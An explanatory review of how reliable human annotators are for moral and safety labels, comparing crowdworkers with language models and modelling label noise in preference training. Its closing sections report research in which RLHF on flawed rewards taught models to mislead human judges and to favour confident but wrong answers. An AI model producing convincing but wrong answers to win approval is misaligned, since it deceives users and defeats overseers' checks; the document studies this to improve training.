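None of the studies of platform quality timed annotators while they produced moral preference labels for a training set. The pilot by Meincke and colleagues comes closest. Its raters did the same kind of task, and very few of its Prolific responses were impossibly fast. *Online panels in social science research* (2019) used a trolley dilemma, but only to test whether online samples would reproduce a well-known effect.

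Annotators on a long contract are probably more careful than the people in these surveys. A developer can stop hiring someone whose work is poor, whereas a survey participant usually leaves after ten minutes. OpenAI's contractors had also passed a screening test. But comparing two moral answers takes much more reading than answering a survey question about whether you talk a lot, so annotators save more time by skipping the reading, and the developer is less likely to notice.

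Howe and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers for their blind ratings of advice in 2023, well after the quality of the site's data had begun to decline. About 73% of raters in their second survey preferred GPT-4's answer. Even if everyone else chose GPT-4, raters who clicked at random could have made up at most 54% of the sample. So at least some raters were responding to the text, though perhaps only to its first two lines. Random clicking could also have contributed to the finding that raters couldn't tell which answer was the machine's, because it pushes the rate of correct guesses towards 50%.

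### Better pay, selection and training

Defenders of crowd work blame bad data on poor hiring. In *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) hold researchers more responsible than platforms for data quality. They were replying to a widely noticed claim that only 14 of 529 people in a Mechanical Turk sample were "human beings".

There is good evidence that screening workers improves data quality. Douglas and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers with and without CloudResearch's filters, at the same pay of $0.96, and the share of high-quality respondents was 62% with the filters and 26% without. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports that the company had assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and approved about 100,000. In Shimoni and Axelrod's experiments, workers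 with Amazon's Masters qualification did better still, and recruiting them adds a fee of only 5% of the worker's pay. Yet only one of 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk required the qualification.

The more popular filter, an approval rate of at least 95%, no longer works. Workers who met it did no better than those recruited without any requirement. One would expect this if researchers approve nearly all submitted work, since almost everyone would then qualify.

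The evidence on pay is thinner. Douglas and colleagues cite a study by Litman and co-authors in which Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India gave better data when they were offered more money. But higher pay per item would not remove the incentive to rush. At 50 cents a pair, an annotator who clicks after 20 seconds would earn $90 an hour, while a careful one would earn $25. Hourly pay would remove that incentive, but annotators could then work too slowly. None of these studies tested whether training helps. Training seems likely to matter more for moral labels than for personality questionnaires, because an annotator can read both answers about the affair closely and still not know how to weigh the husband's interests against the friend's.

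Selecting annotators for reliability also changes whose moral views end up in the data. In Shimoni and Axelrod's main experiment, the Masters averaged 45 years old and the unfiltered workers 33. Age might have little effect on whether someone notices a threat in a passage, but it could well affect what she thinks a friend owes a married couple. A developer who hires only the most reliable annotators should therefore check whether their moral views differ from other people's.

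## How models rank when counted as one more annotator

A developer who doubts her annotators can't test a model against their labels, because the model would be marked wrong wherever it was right and they were wrong. For moral content, though, those labels are usually all she has. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tried to avoid this problem by not assuming that anyone's labels were correct. They added each language model to the pool as one more annotator and estimated everyone's accuracy together. Three models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) typically ranked in the top quarter.

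The labels follow Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Annotators mark each foundation a text expresses, so they should mark sanctity for "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" even if they think the sentence is nonsense. Presumably, "he has a right to know about the affair" expresses fairness and "never betray a friend's secret" expresses loyalty. Someone could label both remarks correctly without knowing whether to tell the husband about the affair. A high rank in this study therefore shows that a model is good at recognizing moral language under a given scheme, which is a different skill from deciding what is right.

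### Estimating the labels and the annotators together

For a single foundation, two numbers describe an annotator's errors. Her miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of texts expressing the foundation that she fails to mark. Her false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of the other texts that she marks anyway. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

```
balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 - miss rate) + (1 - false-alarm rate)]
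```

An annotator who never marks a text as expressing the foundation gets 50%, the same as one who flips a coin. Under plain accuracy, that annotator would score 90% if only a tenth of the texts expressed the foundation.

Nobody knows which texts really express the foundation, so these rates can't be calculated directly. The Dawid-Skene model, a standard method for combining labels from unreliable annotators, estimates the true labels and the error rates together. It can do this in a loop, starting by treating the majority label as correct for every text and calculating how often each annotator errs. It then labels the texts again, giving more weight to the annotators who seem reliable, and recalculates the error rates, repeating both steps until the numbers stop changing. Skorski and Landowska used a variant that searches directly for the error rates that best explain the recorded labels.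 They also built in a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. Without it, the data would fit equally well if everyone were usually wrong and all the true labels were reversed.

The method gives each text a probability for each possible true label:

```
P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1k(y_1) × θ_2k(y_2) × ... × θ_Jk(y_J)
```

Here π_k is how common label k is across all the texts, and θ_jk(y_j) is the probability that annotator j gives label y_j when the true label is k. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1.

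Averaged over all foundations and datasets, Skorski and Landowska estimate that people miss 52.7% of the texts they should mark and raise false alarms on 10.1% of the others. The models miss 19.4% and raise false alarms on 16.1%. Suppose that 30% of texts are moral, and that one of three average annotators marks a text as moral:

```
moral:      0.3 × 0.473 × 0.527 × 0.527 ≈ 0.0394
not moral:  0.7 × 0.101 × 0.899 × 0.899 ≈ 0.0571
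P(moral) = 0.0394 / (0.0394 + 0.0571) ≈ 41%
```

If an average model also marks the text, we multiply the first line by 0.806 and the second by 0.161, which raises the probability to about 78%. The table gives the other combinations.

| People who marked the text | Without a model | Model marks it | Model does not mark it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 41% | 78% | 14% |
| None of three | 8% | 30% | 2% |

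The model's vote changes the first text from probably not moral to probably moral, and the method then counts the model as probably right. The researchers are scoring the model against an answer that its own vote helped determine.

Every annotator influences her own score in this way, but the influence is larger when few people labelled the text. The news collection has only 73,001 labels for 54,867 passages, so at least two-thirds of the passages have a single human label, and the model's label is the second. The average crowdworker in this collection missed 59.8% of the passages that express care and wrongly marked 15.2% of the others, compared with 7.5% and 16.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Suppose again that 30% of passages express care. The probability that a passage expresses care is then 64% if only DeepSeek marks it and 9% if only the crowdworker does. The estimated label matches DeepSeek's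 in both cases, so DeepSeek's rank at the 98th percentile on care is partly a result of its own labels helping to determine the labels it is scored against.

But the method doesn't automatically rank models highly. If a model marked texts at random, its marks would agree with other annotators' only by chance, and the method would estimate that it made many errors. Skorski and Landowska also ran GPT-5 mini on the news passages, and it ranked near the middle of the crowdworkers on three of the five foundations. A high rank is therefore some evidence that a model's labels fit the pattern in people's labels, but the exact percentile deserves little weight.

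### The rankings and their exceptions

The three collections differ in who labelled them. The table shows the range of percentiles for the three main models, first on the five separate foundations and then on whether a text expresses any of them.

| Texts | Annotators | Separate foundations | Any moral content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,686 tweets | 23 trained annotators | 63–100 | 42–54 |
| 54,867 news passages | 654 crowdworkers | 75–98 | 95–100 |
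| 17,885 Reddit comments | 6 trained coders | 43–100 | 14–57 |

Of the 45 results on the separate foundations, 38 were at or above the 75th percentile. GPT-5 mini's results on the news passages were much weaker. It reached the 81st percentile on care and the 76th on fairness, but only the 46th on authority, the 45th on loyalty and the 49th on sanctity.

The models did worse at telling whether a text had any moral content. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked at the 14th percentile on the Reddit comments. The Reddit percentiles are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the researchers counted the model as one of seven annotators. If so, the 14th percentile is the lowest possible rank, and both models did worse than all six trained coders. Even Claude Sonnet 4, at 74% balanced accuracy, was just below the coders' average of 75%.

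A likely reason is that false alarms accumulate, since one on any of the five foundations is enough to mark a text as moral. Llama 4 Maverick's false-alarm rates on Reddit ranged from 10.5% to 28.8%. If these errors were independent, it would mark at least one foundation in about 66% of the comments that expressed none, compared with about 26% for the average coder. The errors are probably not independent, so the real figures would be lower, but the model's would still be higher than the average coder's.

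The near-perfect results for any moral content in the news passages are less informative. Skorski and Landowska warn that this collection records only positive labels, so nobody can tell a passage without moral content from one whose moral content went unlabelled.

The news crowdworkers averaged 62–64% balanced accuracy on the individual moral foundations, where chance is 50%. The trained annotators of tweets and Reddit comments averaged 67–76%. The crowdworkers may have scored lower partly because they worked hastily, but the texts and the number of labels per text also differed. The models' most consistent results, with every percentile at 75 or above, came from the news collection, which had the least accurate annotators and the fewest labels per text.

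### Content that no annotator had marked

On the tweets and Reddit comments, people were more cautious than the models about labeling content as moral, so they missed about half of what the method counted as moral but raised far fewer false alarms. The news crowdworkers were less accurate than the models. They missed about 58% of the moral content and raised slightly more false alarms (about 15% against 13%).

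Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, however rare the content is, which helps the models wherever people are more cautious about saying that a foundation is present. With error rates averaged over all three collections, the average model also beats the average person on plain accuracy, 83% to 77%, if a foundation appears in 30% of texts. If it appears in 10%, the average person is more accurate, 86% to 84%. The two are equally accurate at about 15%.

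The human annotators' caution may have come partly from their instructions. The training guidelines for the tweets warned them against "unfounded speculation about authorial intent", so an annotator who left a doubtful tweet unmarked was perhaps following those guidelines. The prompt for the models only asked them to mark the foundations that a text expressed.

Skorski and Landowska argue that people overlook moral content. They had an independent expert check posts in which a model had found substantially more of it than the annotators, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. They print three posts that Claude Sonnet 4 had marked but no annotator had.

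The most convincing example is a complaint about a therapist who passed on something told to her in confidence. The writer calls her behavior "immoral and extremely disrespectful", so people evidently overlooked some plain moral language. But Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the writer treats confidentiality as sacred, which nothing in the post suggests. A second post urges the owner of a missing cat to report the theft to the police. Claude marked authority because of the appeal to the police, but this seems more like practical advice than a defense of authority. The third asks whether French president Emmanuel Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". Claude inferred concern for people living under a dictatorship, which the writer may well have felt but never mentions.

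In each post, Claude seems to be right that there is some moral content but to identify too many kinds. If that is typical, it would help explain how a model can detect so much moral content and still produce many false positives.

These checks also covered only posts where the model marked more than the people did. To find out who misses more overall, the expert would also need to check posts where people marked more than the model did.

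The expert's verdict is also hard to reconcile with the statistics. In the earlier example, a text that three people left unmarked and a model marked had only a 30% chance of being moral, so such finds should usually be false alarms, but the expert thought they were usually correct. One possible explanation is that the annotators' misses are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. If all three follow the same cautious rule, three unmarked labels are hardly stronger evidence than one. In that case, the method overstates the models' false alarms and understates how good they are at this task. But if the expert was too generous in the same way as Claude, the 30% estimate could still be about right.

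Experience with a labelling scheme may also affect how people apply it. For *The Moralization Corpus*, three experts and two student assistants labelled the same 150 passages as moralizing or not, using the same detailed instructions as the models. The experts agreed with each other most closely, while the models agreed with each other about as well as people did. The experts' closer agreement suggests that averages over a whole pool of annotators, like those of Skorski and Landowska, can hide differences between experienced and inexperienced people. It doesn't show who made more mistakes, because experts who agree can all be wrong.

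### How the labelling rule changes the result

In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) had already compared six models with the Reddit coders on 16,123 of the comments. GPT-4 ranked first, followed by GPT-3.5, and Llama-7B ranked last. They separated the task of deciding whether a comment had any moral content from the task of naming the foundations in a comment that the model could assume was moral. This separation is useful because DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick later did well on most of the individual foundations but badly on the first task.

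Bulla and colleagues also wanted to compare people and models fairly, because they thought low agreement among annotators made the usual answer keys unreliable. Skorski and Landowska report that this comparison favored the models, but they argue that its strict majority labels removed the subtler moral content. They also consider its ranking of annotators statistically fragile. Their own Reddit ranking is fragile too, because with only six coders, moving up or down one place changes a model's percentile by 14 points.

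The criticism of majority labels is serious. If one of three people marks a text as moral, a majority rule labels it not moral, and a model that marks it has raised a false alarm. Under the inclusive rule that other researchers use, one mark is enough, so a model that doesn't mark the text has missed it. Under Dawid-Skene, the answer depends on how reliable the three people are, and the text might be 41% likely to be moral. Skorski and Landowska used the inclusive rule in an earlier study and found that models missed more than expected. In their later study, they found that models miss far less than people. Some of the models and texts differed, but changing the rule could produce much of that reversal even if a model's labels stayed the same.

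### Ratings of conversations for safety

Developers often buy labels about safety rather than moral foundations. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, used a dataset of 350 conversations in which crowdworkers discussed sensitive topics with LaMDA, an older Google chatbot. The dataset avoids the problem of too few labels per text because another 112 crowdworkers rated every conversation. They used five criteria, including harm, unfair bias and misinformation, and the researchers counted a rating as "unsafe" if any of the five applied.

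The human consensus on each conversation was the share of the 112 annotators who called it unsafe. The median annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with that consensus. GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.59, which put it at the 81st percentile of annotators.

However, this was the best of ten results. Movva and colleagues tried five models with two prompts each, one asking only for a rating and the other asking for an analysis first. When they converted the models' ratings to safe or unsafe, the same form as the annotators' ratings, only three of the ten combinations beat the median annotator and two equalled it. Without the analysis, GPT-4's correlation was 0.47. GPT-4o, a newer model, had correlations of 0.48 and 0.51 with the two prompts.

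The average of three randomly chosen annotators also matched the consensus better than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.72, so a developer who bought three labels per conversation would come closer to the consensus than one who relied on GPT-4 alone. When the researchers split the annotators randomly into two halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95. Random error in the consensus therefore can't explain most of GPT-4's disagreements with it.

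GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators called unsafe. In 17 of them, a user asked for advice on a topic such as medicine, law or relationships, and the chatbot gave a harmless reply, for example that it favored honest communication. The annotators apparently thought that a chatbot shouldn't give advice on such topics. GPT-4 rated another 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators called safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot either made a biased remark, such as a flattering stereotype, or responded neutrally to a hateful one.

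Reasonable readers could disagree about whether these conversations are unsafe. If a user asks LaMDA about a friend's affair and it recommends honesty, whether that is unsafe depends on what one thinks chatbots are for. GPT-4's percentile means only that it departed from the consensus less often or less far than most individual annotators did, so it can't settle such questions.

GPT-4 also could not predict which of two groups of annotators would find a conversation more unsafe. Movva and colleagues asked it to compare white annotators with Black, Asian and Latinx annotators in turn, and its predictions had almost no correlation with the real differences. A model can therefore come close to the overall average without being able to predict how groups of annotators differ.

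### Moderators with more and less training

Content moderators work from a written policy, which makes a correct label easier to define. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes the company's process, in which policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples according to it. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, clarify the rule if it was ambiguous, and repeat the process.

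OpenAI also compared GPT-4's labels with those of human moderators. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, the model was about level with lightly trained moderators, but well-trained moderators beat it in every area tested, often by a small margin. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that GPT-4 outperformed the lightly trained moderators in the same test, but agrees that the well-trained ones did better.

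Lightly trained moderators are probably closer to typical annotators, so the result is some evidence that a model could already replace them in 2023. It also suggests that training matters, which the studies of crowdworkers' data quality did not test. But OpenAI ran the test on its own product, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of either gap is weak evidence about current systems. A policy that experts have rewritten until GPT-4 applies it correctly may also suit GPT-4 better than it suits a person.

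OpenAI contrasts this method with Constitutional AI, which it describes as relying mainly on the model's own judgment of what is safe. In moderation, the platform makes the moral decision when it writes the policy, and the moderator applies it. If a platform bans posts that reveal someone's affair, a good moderator removes them even if she thinks the person's spouse should know. GPT-4 could make every decision she would and still have poor judgment about which rule the platform should adopt.

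Even the experts' labels are open to dispute. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compared safety experts' labels for 350 chatbot conversations with those of more than 100 crowdworkers. The two groups disagreed in consistent ways that depended partly on the conversations' content and structure. The researchers argue against treating the experts' labels as simply true and the crowd's disagreement as noise. If they are right, a moderator or model that scores badly against experts may sometimes be applying a different but defensible idea of safety.

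### The alternative annotator test

Unlike the studies above, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a general rule for when a developer may replace a person with a model. The test needs at least three annotators and usually between 50 and 100 labelled items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that annotator and the model each agree with the remaining annotators.

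Suppose five annotators judge a post by someone who kept quiet about a friend's affair. The first labels the silence "acceptable". Of the other four, three label it "wrong" and one "acceptable". The model and the first annotator are each compared with those four. If the model's label is "wrong", it matches three of them, while the first annotator's label matches only one, so the model wins this item. If the model and the first annotator give the same label, each counts as doing at least as well as the other.

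Over all the items, this gives two numbers for each annotator j: the share on which the model did at least as well as she did, ρ_model, and the share on which she did at least as well as the model, ρ_j. The model beats her if, allowing for chance,

```
ρ_model > ρ_j - ε
```

The model passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators. The term ε is a discount for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. With enough items, a model could therefore "beat" an expert if it did at least as well as she did on 75% of items and she did at least as well as the model on 90%. A model that passes is an acceptable replacement given its lower cost, even if its labels are somewhat worse.

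The model's answers don't affect the labels it is compared with, so the test avoids the circularity in the Dawid-Skene ranking. But it favors consensus. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with distinct labels, a judge that always gives the majority's answer does best on this measure. As with majority labels, a model gets no credit for being right where most annotators are wrong.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the ten with some form of prompt. None of the datasets asked for moral verdicts, but two have some bearing on moral labels:

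- Four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall. All the models did well at judging whether a reply was sensitive, but all of them failed on four of the ten questions, often ones that called for more emotional understanding or knowledge of the person's situation.
- Three experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations, much as annotators do when they supply preference labels. No model passed in the main results. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, so the failure may have had as much to do with the small number of items (about 82 per expert) as with the model.

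### Newer models and moral verdicts

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test, includes a dataset of moral verdicts and models from 2026. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how well the three agree, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The model passes if the researchers can be confident that the replacement raises disagreement by less than a tenth.

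The table shows average agreement for four of their datasets when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Scruples contains verdicts on who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes. MultiPref is one of the collections of preference labels that Chevi and colleagues analyzed, and the safety conversations are the 350 that Movva and colleagues used.

| Task | Three people | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra | With Gemma 3 12B |
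|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts (Scruples) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Abusive messages to chatbots | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Preference labels (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Safety of conversations | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

On Scruples, two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other more than three people did. This is the most direct evidence from a recent model that a developer could replace one annotator with a model on moral verdicts and get more consistent labels. Gemini also raised agreement on preference labels, though those cover all kinds of questions, not just moral ones. GPT-5.6 Terra made little difference on Scruples and lowered agreement on preferences, so the result depends on the model as well as the task.

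On safety, Gemma 3 12B fitted in better than the other models, although it is much smaller. With the most favorable prompt for each model, Gemma, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models all passed on the whole pool of annotators. But when Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups of annotators, defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Passing on the whole pool also doesn't require much here, because the three people agree so little to begin with. Agreement could fall from 0.20 to about 0.12 and stay within the permitted margin.

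None of the models passed on another dataset, about hate speech, so good results on one kind of moral label don't carry over to the rest. Across all 20 datasets, which also include images, audio and video, models passed in 47% of cases with their best prompts. Omar and colleagues recommend testing a model on each task before using it.

One dataset had known answers, so it could be used to check the test. It contained photographs that people labelled correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So where a correct answer exists and people usually find it, replacing a person with a model that passes is probably safe.

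Scruples has no such check. Gemini 3.1 Pro could raise agreement because it weighs both sides of a quarrel more carefully than most people, or because it reliably gives the verdict most people would give. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model and the annotators share.

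## How annotator error limits what a model can learn from human labels

A model trained on moral judgments from people who are often wrong could in principle judge better than they do. Whether it does depends mostly on whether the annotators make different mistakes or the same ones. For example, one annotator might pick the better of two answers three times out of four. If five such annotators make different mistakes, their majority would be right more often, and a model trained on thousands of their labels could do better still. The model might never judge better than the annotators if they all make the same mistakes.

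### From agreement to accuracy

Developers seldom know how often annotators are right, but they can measure how often two annotators agree. Suppose two people each compare the two answers about a friend's affair, and one answer really is better. Each picks it with probability p, which is above one half, and neither influences the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

```
agreement = p² + (1 - p)²
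p = ½ × [1 + √(2 × agreement - 1)]
```

If two annotators are equally accurate, 63% agreement implies that p, the chance that each is right, is about 75.5%. The 63% comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), where it is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labeled preferences for an early assistant. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites it as agreement between annotators. If the researchers were better judges than the crowdworkers, the crowdworkers were right less than 75.5% of the time. For example, if the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers were right only about 66% of the time.

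OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT fit the formula better because they measure agreement between annotators. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often (77.3%).

These figures cover prompts of every kind, and agreement about harm may be higher. For *RMB* (2024), a collection of tests for reward models, student annotators agreed 86% of the time about which answer was more harmless and 70% about which was more helpful. But the students worked from lists of each prompt's key features, some written by the model Claude 3 Opus, and people who work from the same list may make the same mistakes.

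| Who agreed | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one person | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 75.5% | 85% | 90% |
| InstructGPT's training annotators | 72.6% | 83.6% | 93% | 97% |
| RMB's annotators, on harmlessness | 86% | 92.4% | 98% | over 99% |

The last three columns assume that every comparison has a correct answer, that annotators are equally skilled and err independently, and that all comparisons are equally hard. If difficulty varies, the same agreement rate can mean lower accuracy. Suppose everyone gets 45% of comparisons right and guesses on the rest. Two annotators then agree on the easy 45% and on half of the others, for a total of about 73%, the same rate as at OpenAI. But each annotator is right only 73% of the time, and a majority of five does no better, because it is still right on only half of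 the hard comparisons. If most annotators also share some mistakes, their accuracy could be lower still. The table therefore shows roughly the best case.

Data from an earlier OpenAI project provide a partial check. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 72% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers to 77%. The formula predicts 78% if errors are independent, so combining labels helped about as much as expected. OpenAI still usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

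### How a model can be more accurate than its annotators

Even with only one label per comparison, a model can become more accurate than a single annotator, because training rewards it for finding patterns that hold across many labels and doesn't require it to reproduce every label.

Suppose a developer collects labels on 1,000 pairs of answers about affairs. In each pair, one answer considers the husband and the other ignores him, and the first is better. The annotators choose it 75% of the time, and their mistakes are random, so nothing in the text reveals which 250 labels are wrong. The reward model fits the labels best by scoring the better answer higher in every pair, by

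```
r_better - r_worse = ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1
```

The model then predicts only 75% of the labels but ranks every pair correctly, because the random mistakes shrink the difference between the scores without reversing it.

Real reward models fall well short of this ideal, but they tolerate random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of a reward model's training labels with arbitrary ones and measured the model's accuracy on a standard test, where guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter of them were arbitrary, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were.

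Early reward models give mixed evidence on whether models become more accurate than their annotators. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If the researchers were better judges than the crowdworkers, the model had probably become more accurate than the people who trained it. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they had not seen 69.6% of the time. Under the assumptions behind the table, a perfect judge would have matched those choices about 84% of the time, and a score of 69.6% implies that the models were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than a single annotator.

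A developer who knows how often random mistakes occur can also correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is larger when the model disagrees with a label. If a share ε of the labels is reversed at random, the corrected version is

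```
corrected loss = [(1 - ε) × loss(label as given) - ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 - 2ε)
```

On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the reversed labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

Estimates of ε vary widely. The guide says 5–20% covers most real data, while *PORT* (2026) cites estimates of 20–40% for commonly used collections. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the rate at 39% in HH-RLHF, the published version of Anthropic's labels. If 39% of the labels were plain mistakes, a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of the labels. Anthropic's researchers, who were surely not perfect judges, agreed with about 63% of the crowdworkers' choices. Many of the labels counted as noisy were therefore probably close calls rather than plain mistakes.

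The same paper finds that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, so a single error rate doesn't describe the data well. A correction based on the average label would be too weak for ambiguous questions, such as one about an affair, and too strong for clear ones, such as one about armed robbery.

### Mistakes that most annotators share

Combining labels by majority vote increases error when most annotators are wrong in the same way. If each annotator recognized a certain kind of subtle harm only 40% of the time, a majority of three would recognize it 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) presents evidence of such a shared bias. When annotators are inconsistent about whether something is harmful, their answers tend to err on the permissive side rather than scatter evenly around a stable view.

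Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They asked models to write 1,500 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, in a more or less assertive tone or in simpler or more complex language. One group of Prolific users rated the texts' overall quality, another looked for specific errors, and a third rated the tone. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

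The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive texts. By the researchers' count, the least assertive texts contained fewer factual errors than normal, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Ratings of assertiveness and quality also correlated at 0.68, though good texts may simply sound more confident. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked for errors, and they admit their checks were not strictly unbiased.

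Carelessness probably doesn't explain these results. In a related experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and the crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. But they apparently let an overall impression influence their other judgments, since they also marked the misplaced answers as less factually accurate, although being misplaced doesn't make an answer false. In the same experiment, factual errors lowered the overall quality ratings much less than a refusal to answer did.

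Anthropic's reward model shows that such a weakness can survive training. It scored 86% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people reportedly average 75%, but all three of its confident mistakes were failures of honesty. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer the assistant admits that it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The model scored the fluent answer much higher. Bai and colleagues had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but they did not expect much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Training had apparently averaged out many of the annotators' random mistakes but not this shared weakness.

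Reinforcement learning can then magnify the mistake. Suppose annotators choose the better answer except when the worse one sounds much more confident, which happens in 10% of pairs. Their labels are 90% accurate, but the reward model learns to give extra points for confidence. Training pushes the assistant toward answers that score highly, and sounding confident is easier than being right. Eventually nearly all its answers sound confident, including the wrong ones, so the misplaced confidence that misled annotators in 10% of pairs becomes normal.

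### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on tasks with known answers. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method used for InstructGPT. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a different small model wrote programs.

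People then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version they were judging. The 35 people who judged the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

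The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on votes from ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare chatbots' answers, and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they imitated a hurried human check by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. The table shows how much more often people approved of the outputs after training, and how often they accepted wrong ones.

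| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ChatbotArena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct in any of the three cases. After training with the second reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the outputs in the reading task, which is worse than chance. The trained model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and at keeping its arguments consistent. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

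The time limit made the reading task very hard, because an average passage was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read. But the people whose judgments trained the second reward model had no time limit, and the language model still learned to mislead. Giving annotators more time may not be enough to prevent this.

The models were small and are now old, and neither task involved morality. But a developer would have more trouble noticing the problem on a moral question. Wen and colleagues could compare approval with an answer key, which a developer training a model to give advice about affairs would not have. The developer would see only that approval was rising, which better advice would also produce.

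### A model's labels have the same weakness

Replacing annotators with a model removes much of the random error but leaves the systematic error. Banerjee and colleagues had one model, Qwen 3 32B, judge each pair of answers 32 times, shuffling the order of the answers. On average, 92% of its votes on helpfulness matched its own majority. If 32 independent people agreed so closely, they would almost certainly be right, but Qwen's votes can all share the same bias. If it undervalues the husband's interests in one answer about an affair, it will probably do so in thousands of others.

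*DeDPO* (2026) describes this pattern for image generation, where a model's preferences differed from people's in consistent, identifiable ways rather than at random. It concludes that corrections for randomly reversed labels do not suit a model's labels, so it instead uses a small set of high-quality human labels to find and remove the bias.

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) treats human evaluations as noisy and model evaluations as biased, the same contrast that Lambert's rule of thumb draws for training data. Using human labels to correct a model's labels suits a developer who wants to know what people prefer, but a developer who wants the better moral answer can't assume that human labels are suitable for this.

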